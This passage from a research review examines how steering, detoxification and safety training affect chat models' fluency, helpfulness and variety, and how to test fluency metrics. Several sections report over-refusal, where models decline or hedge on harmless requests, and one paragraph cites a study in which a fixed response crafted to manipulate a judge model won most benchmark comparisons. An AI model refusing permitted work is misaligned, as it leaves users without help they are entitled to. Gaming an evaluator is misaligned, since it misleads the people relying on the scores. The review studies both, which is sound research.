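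*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a similar threshold for steering towards various concepts. Fluency, as judged by a model that saw only the output, held steady until about 40% of the tested range of steering strengths and collapsed beyond that. The steered concept also appeared most often at about 40%, so stronger steering damaged the text without making the concept appear more often.

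People may not agree on the point at which steering damages a text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human ratings of comprehensibility varied considerably at high steering strengths and depended on the prompt as well as the strength. A model judge's ratings varied much less. The study concludes that researchers need to set the strength separately for each emotion they steer towards.

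### When perplexity raises a false alarm

Perplexity can also rise when readers notice little or no damage. DExperts raised GPT-2's perplexity by 27%, but people rated the two systems equally fluent. Liu and colleagues had three workers judge each of 240 pairs of continuations, so they would probably have detected a large difference.

A few improbable words, such as a compliment where the scoring model rated an insult as more likely, are enough to cause such a rise in perplexity, even if the rest of the text is ordinary. In a 20-token continuation, a single word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2 raises perplexity by 36%, and two such words raise it by 86% (own calculation).

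*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* probably misreports the perplexity gap between its method and DExperts as 109%. The method trains an extra block on top of GPT-2 to separate toxic from harmless text. The paper's table gives the method a perplexity of 159.66, which is 67% higher than the 95.58 for DExperts. The same table lists a 53% increase for DExperts, so the 109% and 53% figures are probably both measured against GPT-2, on a subset of the texts.

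Forty-five people rated how three detoxified systems continued 20 prompts. They rated this method more grammatical and more fluent overall than DExperts, and equally coherent, so the perplexity ranking of the two systems was wrong. But the method's fluency rating was 3.39 out of 5, between "limited" and "understandable", and nobody rated plain GPT-2. The perplexities also came from toxic prompts, while the raters' prompts came from a set that was half harmless. Perplexity exaggerated the damage relative to DExperts, but some of the damage was probably real, since the paper reports incoherent texts.

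A similar rise in perplexity can accompany a severe loss of fluency. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) tested an older method that removes information about gender or race from the model's predictions regardless of context. Perplexity rose by 62%, from 11.35 to 18.40, and human ratings of fluency fell from 4.03 to 2.03 out of 5.

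Perplexity can also overstate fluency. In one setting, Yang and colleagues' own detoxification method had a perplexity of 22.64, compared with 25.45 for GPT-2, which they describe as better fluency. But their human raters scored it slightly below GPT-2, at 3.77 compared with 3.86. Its perplexity is low partly because the system discards any text above a perplexity threshold and tries again with a milder intervention. The same raters also scored DExperts slightly below GPT-2, at 3.71, so DExperts may reduce fluency slightly, an effect that Liu and colleagues' comparison did not detect.

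Average perplexity can also hide how the damage is distributed. When Liu and colleagues steered for positive or negative sentiment, PPLM, an older method, had average perplexities of 142 and 182. They attribute these averages to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that a few continuations had broken down while most were normal.

Human ratings of fluency also have limits, because a model can become less capable while its short continuations still read well. When Welbl and colleagues filtered toxic documents out of the training data, these ratings barely changed, but the most strictly filtered model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

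### Some people's language suffers more

Average scores can also hide harm that falls mainly on particular groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* compares harmless tweets in "white-aligned English" with equivalent tweets in African-American English and with harmless tweets that mention minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM, which repeatedly adjusts the model's activations to satisfy a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on those mentioning minority identities.

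The gap in perplexity between African-American English and white-aligned English grew with the strength of steering. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English. With strong steering by GeDi, which uses a second model to favour nontoxic tokens, the ratio reached almost 400.

Because these are reference perplexities, the study also had crowdworkers compare the models' own continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The workers rated every method except ordinary fine-tuning on nontoxic text as less fluent than GPT-2. They rated continuations of African-American English prompts consistently lower, with the biggest difference in staying on topic. For a prompt about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued the white-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the African-American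 version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

The likely cause is the data used to train the systems to detect toxicity. Annotators who are unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, and steering then pushes the model away from them. Part of the overall loss may instead arise because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets.

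Welbl and colleagues found the same inequality when they filtered the training data. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412 nats per token), but filtering increased the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

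They also found that after strong detoxification, human raters judged harmless most of the texts that the classifier still rated as very likely toxic. Of the texts it flagged from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay", so reducing the toxicity score further could suppress harmless mentions of gay people.

### What predicts damage

Steering is most likely to damage the text when researchers apply a strong edit to the activations at every token, the model is easily disrupted, and the prompt is toxic or in a dialect that the classifier misjudges. The strength of the edit doesn't reliably predict damage on its own, since a setting that is harmless in one model can severely damage the text from another.

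Some steering methods damage the text more than others, even when the goal is the same. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares ways of giving a model emotions and personality traits. Prompts kept text quality high, though it dipped slightly when they asked for strong intensity, and fine-tuning came close to the best prompts. Adding vectors to the activations could express a trait more strongly than prompting, but only at strengths that clearly harmed the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 with steering vectors and about 88 with prompts. The average for vectors includes tasks for which they worked badly, such as imitating public figures.

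A milder intervention can reduce fluency only slightly. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steers the values a model emphasises and reports judged fluency of 4.16 out of 5 without steering and 3.98 to 4.00 with it.

In activation steering, the location of an edit can matter as much as its size. Li and colleagues measured a perplexity of 39 when they added their vectors to the attention heads of GPT-2 Large, and 148 when they added them to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The model was also more toxic with the feed-forward edit.

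The direction of steering also matters. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when researchers induced an extreme trait than when they suppressed one. Detoxification mostly suppresses traits, while prosocial steering may also try to add one, such as compassion. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for adding compassion lengthened replies from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at high strengths. Two other methods did not, and steering for honesty left the length stable.

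Steering does not reliably do less damage to the text of larger models. When Li and colleagues steered models at the same strength, perplexity rose by 19% for LLaMA2-13B, 27% for MPT-7B, 65% for LLaMA2-7B and 106% for OPT-6.7B (own calculation). OPT-6.7B also remained the most toxic of the four.

The prompt may make the largest difference. DExperts had a perplexity of 32.4 on Liu and colleagues' harmless prompts, but 74.4 in Li and colleagues' tests, where half the prompts were toxic. The unsteered model's perplexity was similar in both studies (25.5 and 27.3). The studies' settings differ somewhat, and part of the gap must arise because harmless continuations of toxic prompts get high perplexity even when they are fluent. But toxic prompts also make the task harder, because they leave the system fewer words that are both harmless and natural.

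## What do present-day chat models lose when they are made safer?

Current chat models write grammatical, connected sentences with or without safety training. Garbled text still appears when researchers edit a model's activations too strongly or when a model has had too little training in a language, but researchers now worry more about what the replies contain. A safer model may refuse harmless requests, leave out useful information, or give nearly the same answer every time.

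Over-refusal means declining or hedging on a harmless request. A typical trigger is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains the word "kill".

### Helpfulness in several languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison. It pairs each of four open chat models with a version that other developers had edited to remove the refusal behaviour. On harmful prompts in English, the original models gave unsafe replies 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 30% to 84% for the edited versions.

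Yoon and colleagues measured helpfulness with harmless prompts that look sensitive, because ordinary prompts rarely trigger a model's safety training. They drew 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the last of which contains the prompts that most resemble harmful ones. GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai for the main study, and the full results also cover French and Ukrainian.

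GPT-5-mini then compared the two replies to each prompt twice, with their order swapped the second time. It was instructed to prefer the reply that answered more of the request and to give no credit for refusing or moralising. The table shows the edited version's win rate in percent, averaged over the three collections (own calculation). A tie counts as half a win, so two equally helpful models would score 50.

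| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 47.5 |
| French | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 41.4 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 35.5 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 43.1 |
| Ukrainian | 56.1 | 41.2 | 44.7 | 30.0 |

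Yoon and colleagues call this win rate the "Safety Cost". The name is misleading, because the judge found the safety-trained original more helpful in 26 of the 32 cells. In English, the edited version won most comparisons only with Llama on OR-Bench-Hard (57.8%), and edited Gemma won 7.5% of the comparisons on OR-Bench.

Removing the refusals also did some damage to the models, so this comparison doesn't prove that safety training made them more helpful. On a set of ordinary multilingual tests, Gemma's average fell from 66.0 to 62.2 and Qwen3's from 69.2 to 65.5, while Llama's barely changed (68.9 to 68.5). A model that had never received safety training might have beaten the originals more often than these edited versions did.

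The differences between languages are better evidence, since the edit did about the same damage in each language. Across the main study's five translated languages, the edited version's win rate averaged 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. In these two models, safety training seems to disadvantage speakers of other languages more than English speakers.

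Part of that gap comes from length. The edited Gemma's English replies were typically 29% shorter than the original's, but its replies in the other languages were about as long. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gaps shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points. On ordinary prompts, the gaps were 6.2 points for Gemma and about zero for Qwen2.5, so most of the effect is specific to requests that look sensitive.

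The paper concludes that speakers of other languages consistently pay more, but the other two models don't support this. Llama's average gap was only 0.6 points. Qwen3's ran the opposite way when its reasoning mode was off: the edited version won 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese and 44% to 47% in the other four languages. (The Qwen3 column in the table doesn't match these results and appears to come from the reasoning mode.)

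Yoon and colleagues' safety results give little support to their view that Qwen3's safety training does not take effect outside English, which would make replies in other languages both less safe and less restricted. Qwen3 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages, with the lowest rate in Chinese.

### Refusals and thinner answers

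The obvious way for a safe model to be unhelpful is to refuse harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard in English, Gemma refused 22% of the harmless prompts and its edited version refused none. On OR-Bench, Gemma refused only 1%.

We can estimate how much refusals matter from the differences between languages. The middle column below shows how many more refusals safety training added in the five other languages than in English. The last column shows how much higher the edited version's win rate was there. Both are averages in percentage points (own calculation).

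| Model and prompts | Additional refusals | Additional wins for the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, XSTest | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| Gemma, OR-Bench | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemma, OR-Bench-Hard | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5, XSTest | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 2.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench-Hard | 10.8 | 14.2 |

Each additional refusal per hundred prompts can raise the edited version's win rate by at most one percentage point. Refusals could therefore explain most of the gap on the hardest prompts, but less than a third of it on OR-Bench. The rest of the gap must come from comparisons where both replies answered the question.

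In one such pair, the models were asked how to test security cameras, and Qwen2.5 listed ten sensible checks. The edited version listed fourteen, including tests of camera movement and connected alarms, and the judge found its answer slightly better because it covered more. Both lists are fluent, and a user who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

To see how common this was, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the judge's reasons into categories, using only pairs in which both versions had answered. The most common reasons were that the preferred reply had more usable steps or examples, or covered more of the topic. Accuracy and clear organisation came next. They conclude that safety training makes answers less informative and less precise. But the categories also include the judge's reasons for preferring the safety-trained reply.

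### Retraining and human judges

Because the edited versions are imperfect stand-ins, Yoon and colleagues also trained two models. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has not been trained as a chat model, and learned from the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. The researchers mixed in 20,000 more ordinary instructions for one model and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model without safety data.

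| Language | Win rate without safety data (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 57.9 |
| Chinese | 41.5 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 |
| Arabic | 41.4 |
| Thai | 39.5 |

The English result is the study's clearest sign of lost helpfulness. With 300 prompts, the standard error is at most 2.9 points, so a lead of 7.9 points over an even split is unlikely to be due to chance (own calculation).

The results in the other languages are harder to explain. The safety-trained model won clearly, but the two models would have tied at about 50% if the English safety data had had no effect there. The safety examples may have contained fuller answers than the ordinary instructions they replaced. The two training sets also differed in language, since the ordinary instructions covered all six languages.

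Yoon and colleagues take the retraining as support for their method because English comes out highest for Qwen3 in both experiments. They acknowledge that the retraining can't confirm their main finding, which concerns the opposite pattern in Gemma and Qwen2.5. They left Korean out because both small models often wrote broken Korean with faulty word spacing. Safety training didn't cause this failure of fluency, since it also affected the model without safety data.

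The judge's choices agreed fairly well with people's. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs, and agreement beyond chance (kappa) was between 0.63 and 0.66. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, gave nearly the same win rates as the judge on a subset.

### Over-refusal in 2026

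Leading models now do well on the older collections of harmless prompts, but not on all the harder collections. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave no answer to 23.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. The model itself refused 6.2%, and a separate classifier that screens requests blocked the other 17.4%.

The same paper shows that researchers can easily miscount refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when a judge assessed the replies, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. The method undercounted Opus 5's refusals (7.0% against 11.5%) because that model phrased them conversationally.

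Over-refusal also depends heavily on the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, running each prompt five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time overall and 91.7% of the time on the benign prompts, although there were only twelve of those. DeepSeek R1 never refused. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time, but its rate rose to 86.7% under one alternative framing of the prompts, so a low refusal rate on one version of a test may not hold on another.

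In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. Those prompts cover different topics from the biology test, so the two results don't conflict.

Separate classifiers can make a chat model safer without changing the model itself. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable and Mythos as the same model, with classifiers added only to Fable. As with BlenderBot's safety filter, the replies that get through are the ones the model would have written anyway, so the loss is limited to the requests that the classifiers flag.

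The size of that loss depends on what happens after a request is flagged. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while outside developers got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, but describes the biology and cybersecurity filters as quite sensitive. People who work in those fields could therefore be interrupted often even if the average rate is low.

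### Rewarding safe help

If much of the loss comes from refusals, developers can try to train models to give whatever help is safe, an approach OpenAI calls safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the reason for this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material, one worded neutrally and one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the neutral request in full and flatly refused the other. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the details even when the request was neutral, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

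The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without risky detail, and a polite refusal with reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply as follows:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. To use invented numbers, a detailed but dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0 gets a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with a useful alternative might get 0.5. Das and Srihari's ranking score also multiplied quality by safety, but they measured quality by overlap with a reference reply. OpenAI's helpfulness score doesn't require a reference reply, and it can be high even when the model declines the request, provided the alternatives serve the user's underlying goal.

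OpenAI tested the method by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 real prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each set of comparisons. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal model in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's content policy, so they weren't simply checking whether the models had learned it.

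An automatic grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 on about 9,000 prompts. The safe-completion model gained more than a point on malicious requests, but only a little on harmless and ambiguous ones. The large gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark. The grader also scored helpfulness only for replies it had judged safe. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although its failures tended to be less severe.

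This experiment shows that some of the usual loss of helpfulness is avoidable. Both models had safety training, so it can't show whether safety costs helpfulness compared with no safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a related approach, editing a model's activations so that it still refuses the same requests but explains why and suggests constructive alternatives.

Changing how safety examples are written need not harm other abilities either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tried to reduce false refusals by varying which parts of a refusal were used in safety training. Some models were trained only on the reasons for refusing, without a statement of refusal. Scores on six standard benchmarks barely differed between the variants. Those benchmarks measure general ability, not whether the replies became more pleasant or natural to read.

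More recent models have become both safer and more helpful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while being more helpful on legitimate ones. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats. Astra is a more capable model overall, so safety training may not be the reason it is more helpful. Still, the result shows that a developer can make a new model safer than the last one without making it less helpful.

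### Sameness and the "alignment tax"

A model can give a helpful answer each time and still lose variety, as the OPT models did when Meade and colleagues added safety examples to the models' prompts. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured this loss in newer models. Liu asked Qwen3-14B and its base model 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers to each question.

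Liu then grouped answers with similar wording. Two answers went into the same group if they shared at least 40% of the distinct two-character sequences that appeared in either, or if they were linked through a third answer. All ten of the aligned model's answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model. For instance, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, an aligned model said ten times, in slightly different words, that they pass through the body harmlessly.

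"Alignment tax" usually refers to abilities that a model loses through alignment training, often measured by its scores on standard tests. Yoon and colleagues also apply the term to false refusals, and note that others have used "safety tax" for a loss of reasoning ability. Liu gives "alignment tax" a narrower meaning:

alignment tax = 1 − (number of groups ÷ number of answers)

The aligned Qwen model averaged 3.58 groups per question and the base model 9.26, which gives taxes of 0.64 and 0.07 respectively (own calculation). Liu is concerned with detecting errors. Some systems ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning, but this method misses the error if the model repeats the same wrong answer ten times.

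The effect was much smaller with other training methods. In the table, "examples" means training a model to imitate good answers, and "preferences" means training it on pairs of answers with the better one marked.

| Model | Questions with a single group (%) | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0 | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, aligned | 28.5 | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, aligned | 5.5 | 7.27 |
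| Mistral-7B-Instruct, aligned | 1.0 | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0 | 9.28 |
| The same after examples | 1.5 | 8.63 |
| The same after preferences (Zephyr) | 4.0 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0 | 9.46 |
| The same after examples | 0.0 | 9.02 |
| The same after preferences and tasks with checkable answers (Tulu 3) | 0.5 | 9.31 |

Liu blames preference training for the collapse into a single answer, but the evidence from the mean number of groups is less clear. In the Zephyr series, the mean fell about as much during training on examples (0.65) as during training on preferences (0.62). In the Tulu 3 series, the last stage restored most of the variety that training on examples had removed.

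The 28.5% also depends on how Liu ran the test. Answers were limited to 40 tokens, which leaves little room for variation. In a check with 50 questions, the share with a single group was 32% at 40 tokens but only 8% at 200. The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct are also hard to reconcile. Liu reports a share of 1.0% in the main comparison but 63.3% in a smaller check with a stricter similarity requirement of 0.6, which should have produced more groups and therefore a lower share. The contrast between Qwen and its base model is large enough that some loss of variety is likely, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

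None of these comparisons isolates safety training. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, answer concisely and write in a style that people prefer, and any of these could make its answers more alike. Repeated refusals don't explain the sameness, because the models rarely refused TruthfulQA questions. Sameness isn't always a loss, since ten matching answers about watermelon seeds are fine if the answer is right. Ten matching replies to someone who wants to talk about a bad day would soon feel canned, but Liu didn't test dialogue.

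## How can a researcher tell no cost from a metric that cannot see one?

If a fluency score stays the same after steering, the replies may be as well written as before, or the score may not respond to the kind of damage steering caused. To tell which, researchers need to find out what the score responds to, then design the comparison so that a loss of fluency would change the score.

### What word overlap measures

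*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether word overlap agrees with people's opinions of a reply. The researchers showed volunteers five possible replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system. The volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the ratings. The correlation is 1 if the score and the ratings order the replies identically and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

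| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Ratings by the other half of the volunteers | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The volunteers agreed closely with one another, but overlap scores correlated only weakly with their ratings on Twitter and not detectably on Ubuntu. Each dataset had only 100 replies, so even the strongest correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.52 (own calculation).

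A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. On Ubuntu, a score based on the similarity of averaged word vectors was 0.650 for one model and 0.130 for another, each with a margin of 0.003, but its correlation with the ratings was −0.14.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared ChrF scores with native speakers' ratings on a task related to making dialogue models safer, in which 20 systems rewrote toxic sentences politely in nine languages. Earlier evaluations had used ChrF, which counts the character sequences that a text shares with a reference text, to measure fluency. ChrF's correlation with the speakers' fluency ratings was close to zero in five languages, including English. In three of those five (Arabic, German and Ukrainian), it predicted fairly well whether a rewrite had kept the original meaning.

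Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, found a similar strength in chrF. They had language models damage the meaning of reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. ChrF fell reliably as the damage increased, while BLEU tracked the damage poorly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Character overlap apparently contains useful information about content but very little about fluency.

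### How damage cancels out in perplexity

Reference perplexity doesn't reliably predict which chatbot people prefer. Roller and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots, with 2.7 and 9.4 billion parameters, on the same conversations. The larger one had lower perplexity on all four datasets, averaging 8.59 compared with 8.98, but judges found the smaller one more engaging in 56% of comparisons. That lead may be due to chance, but the judges still showed no preference for the model with lower perplexity.

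They also built a small chatbot that retrieves a human-written reply and draws on it to write its own. Its perplexity was slightly worse than the ordinary version's (14.16 against 13.76), but judges significantly preferred it when neither chatbot had a minimum reply length.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) exposed other blind spots in output perplexity by scoring deliberately damaged text. GPT-2 Large assigned human-written Wikipedia paragraphs a perplexity of 25.6. It assigned a far better score, 4.5, to meaningless sequences of four-word phrases chosen at random from the ten most frequent in Wikipedia.

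Some kinds of damage therefore raise output perplexity and others lower it, so they can cancel out. Suppose a model's replies are equally long and each has a perplexity of 15. Steering turns 5% of them into gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000 and another 10% into repetitive loops with a perplexity of 2. Averaged over all tokens, perplexity is then 15.1, almost unchanged, although 15% of the replies are ruined (own calculation).

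*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) used prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering to make eight models write about particular concepts, such as carrots. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with a judge model's fluency ratings. Some texts got a low perplexity although they repeated the same sentence about being a carrot. Others got a high one because they were original, such as a description of a sock whispering as it slid across a drawer.

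A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated at 0.81 with judged fluency. It works well here because much of the damage was repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler losses. It would also give a perfect score to "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" because no word in it repeats.

### How far to trust a judge model

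Judge models can respond to more kinds of damage, but their ratings need checking too. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency marks, on a scale from 0 to 2, matched the judge's in 85% of cases (own calculation), with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.62. That is good enough to detect large differences between methods, but the judge could miss small ones.

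The judge's safety training also often kept it from scoring how well a text followed the instruction when the prompt was toxic. Researchers should report these missing scores, because they occur on the prompts where steering matters most.

Perplexity and a judge model's fluency scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same steering method. Wang and colleagues applied a standard form of activation steering to several models. On one dataset, LLaMA's perplexity rose by 49%, but its judged fluency barely changed (1.50 to 1.49). Mistral's perplexity rose by only 17%, but its judged fluency fell from 1.65 to 1.04.

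People rated LLaMA's texts slightly lower with Wang and colleagues' own method, but the judge's scores did not show this drop. With the standard method, the judge's average score fell from 1.46 to 1.34 (own calculation), and people's ratings fell from 1.89 to 1.75. People rated only 60 texts per system, so the mismatch for Wang and colleagues' method could be chance.

Outside English, the best judge of fluency varies by language. Protasov and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B agreed most closely with people's fluency ratings in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. In Amharic and Chinese, a specialised translation metric did better than any of the judge models. A judge checked only in English may therefore miss a loss of fluency in other languages.

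### Testing the score before using it

A paper that reports perplexity should state whether it was measured on the reference replies or on the model's own. Perplexity on the reference replies would stay the same even if a decoding fault garbled every reply the model generated.

Perplexity also depends on how it is averaged. If 5% of replies have a perplexity of 1,000 and the rest have 15, averaging the log probabilities over all tokens gives 18.5, while averaging the perplexities of individual replies gives 64 (own calculation). Papers that average differently could therefore report perplexities that differ by a factor of three even if steering had no effect.

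The next step is to damage some of the unsteered model's replies on purpose and check that the score gets worse. A researcher can damage 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of them in ways that steering plausibly might, such as repeating a phrase, dropping small words, shuffling word order or replacing natural wording with a stilted statement of a norm. He et al. count a metric as failing if it doesn't score the damaged text below the original, and they expect the score to fall as the damage increases. F1 fails on shuffled words, however many replies are damaged, because it ignores word order.

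This test also shows the smallest loss of fluency the score can detect. Suppose F1 varies by 2% between training runs. If a garbled reply has no overlap with its reference, F1 can reveal garbling only when it affects more than 2% of replies. If stilted wording removes a fifth of a reply's overlap, more than 10% of replies must become stilted before the drop in F1 exceeds the variation between runs (own calculation). An unchanged F1 can't rule out losses smaller than these.

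The damage has to match the quality being measured. Eigler and colleagues damaged meaning, so a metric that passes their test may still miss clumsy grammar. They also compared the metric rankings from their damage tests with those from human ratings. For questions and answers, the two rankings correlated above 0.9 in several settings, but for summaries the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83. Damage tests can therefore expose a bad metric, but they don't replace human ratings. Eigler and colleagues also warn against using the same model to create the damage and to judge it.

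Researchers who use a judge model should also test it with changes that ought not to affect its score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) alters blank lines and spacing, or paraphrases the text, and checks that the score stays the same. *BabelJudge* (2026) instead makes a reply longer and worse by repeating sentences, so a judge that scores the padded version higher is rewarding length.

Human judges can also miss problems. In 100 conversations, one of Roller and colleagues' chatbots used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in a similar amount of human conversation. Training against overused phrases cut the count to 60, but judges showed no significant preference for the new version. Roller and colleagues think the repetition didn't become annoying because the conversations were short, at about 14 turns, and judges read each one separately. Researchers could test whether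 judges can notice the problem by including some deliberately damaged replies.

### A model with only one reply

Every comparison should include a fake model that gives the same safe reply to every message, such as an offer to change the subject. A safety classifier will probably give it an excellent score. If it also scores well on the quality metrics, those metrics can't show that a steered model still responds to what the user wrote.

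Some dialogue metrics fail this test badly. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a single fixed reply scored close to the maximum of 1 on two trained dialogue metrics, and orders of magnitude higher than human replies on a third. Copying the conversation back to the user also scored very well on most of the metrics. The study selected its fixed replies for their high scores, so a canned line chosen for safety might not score as high.

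More recent judge models are also vulnerable. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that giving the same response to every prompt, one designed to manipulate the judge, achieved an 86.5% win rate on a popular benchmark.

A high fluency score for a canned reply can be correct. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* instructs its fluency judge not to penalise replies for being off-topic or incomplete, so the judge should rate a grammatical canned reply highly. Researchers who use such a judge need separate measures of relevance and variety.

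### Looking where steering has an effect

Averages over a whole test set can hide a severe loss in a few conversations. If steering alters 2% of replies and halves their score, the average falls by only 1% (own calculation). In general:

change in the average = share of replies affected × average change in those replies

The formula assumes that the affected replies had a typical score to begin with.

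This dilution is even worse in human comparisons where judges must choose a winner. Suppose judges prefer the original reply 75% of the time when steering has changed it, and choose at random when the two replies are identical. If steering changes 2% of replies, the original wins 50.5% of comparisons. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 78,000 comparisons, but only about 30 if judges saw just the altered replies (own calculation).

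Researchers should report a separate score for the prompts on which steering changes the reply. This is easy with a filter, because the system records when it intervenes. Fine-tuning may change the wording of nearly every reply, so it is better to select prompts in advance, based on what the user wrote. Yoon and colleagues did this with harmless prompts that look sensitive. Selecting prompts afterwards, based on how good the steered replies look, would exaggerate or hide the loss of fluency, depending on whether the bad or good replies were kept.

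Researchers must also check that steering worked, because a method that doesn't change the text can't reduce its fluency. When Macocco and colleagues applied activation steering to models that had learned to follow instructions, most of the texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Fluency stayed near the maximum, but the models barely mentioned the intended concept.

### Separating safety from everything else

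Scores against reference replies can improve because the references are safe, as the two-group model showed. To detect this, researchers can collect two human replies to each test prompt, one prosocial and one not, and score the model against each set. Because both sets answer the same prompts, differences in topic don't distort the result. If steering raises the model's score against the prosocial replies and lowers it against the others, it has changed the content of the model's replies, but the scores don't show whether those replies are well written. A drop against both sets may mean the model has become less fluent, though a harmless change in style could also cause it.

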